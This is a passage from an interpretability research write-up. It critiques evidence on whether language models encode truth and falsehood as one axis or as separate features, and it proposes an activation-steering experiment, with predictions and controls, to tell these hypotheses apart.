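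This explanation works only where the model already gave the correct answer a high probability, and an 8B model probably doesn't do that for many of these questions. The wrong answers also came from other questions, so steering might have made the model better at rejecting irrelevant names. The reported results cover one model, one layer and one steering strength, with no matching test in the opposite direction. The finding justifies looking for separate effects on truth and falsehood but is weak evidence that they exist.

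### A direct test of opposition

None of these experiments compares adding a truth direction with subtracting a separately estimated falsehood direction. That comparison could directly test whether models encode truth and falsehood as one axis or as separate features.

1. Collect true and false statements that the model judges correctly in several wordings. Add statements that it can't judge but that contain only familiar names, such as "Riga has an even number of trees". With invented names, u and v would both include a signal for familiarity.
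2. Compute u as the average for true statements minus the average for statements the model can't judge, and v as the average for false statements minus that same average. Use some topics to find the directions and others to test them.
3. Push the activations of a statement, then ask about it. Ask in separate prompts whether there is reason to think it true, whether there is reason to think it false, and whether the model can tell. Information flows only forwards, so the statement's own activations are the same whichever question follows.
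4. Assign the possible answers to random letters, so that a direction for saying "Yes" can't succeed.

For a known falsehood, the main possibilities predict different results:

| Push | Single axis | Separate features | Truth axis plus knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add u | More support for true, less for false | More support for true, same for false | More support for true, less for false, few "can't tell" answers |
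| Subtract v | Exactly the same as adding u | Same support for true, less for false | More support for true, less for false, many "can't tell" answers |

The same comparison should also work on known truths, by adding v or subtracting u. Researchers should use small pushes and measure log-odds instead of probabilities. In the earlier example of a model that leans towards "FALSE", the push changes the log-odds by exactly 3 in both directions, so the misleading imbalance disappears. Researchers should also compare u and v at strengths that disturb neutral text equally, as Sadeghi and Becker do, and include random directions of the same strength.

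Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with "I don't know" answers shows why both the third question and the random directions are needed. They steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure facts. The share of "I don't know" answers rose by 18 to 44 percentage points where a model had been giving unstable wrong answers, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had been repeating the same wrong answer. Steering can therefore move a model towards giving no verdict, which a forced choice between yes and no would miss. Random directions also had more effect on the unstable answers, though much less than the "unknown" direction, so uncertain answers are also easier to disturb in general.

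Any difference between adding u and subtracting v would still need careful interpretation, because adding u to a known falsehood could produce an activation unlike any that the model normally computes, which might make its answers erratic. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's answers about the altered statement with its answers about a contested claim, one with real evidence on both sides. If the answers are similar, adding u has probably produced a state that can also occur when the model reads ordinary text.
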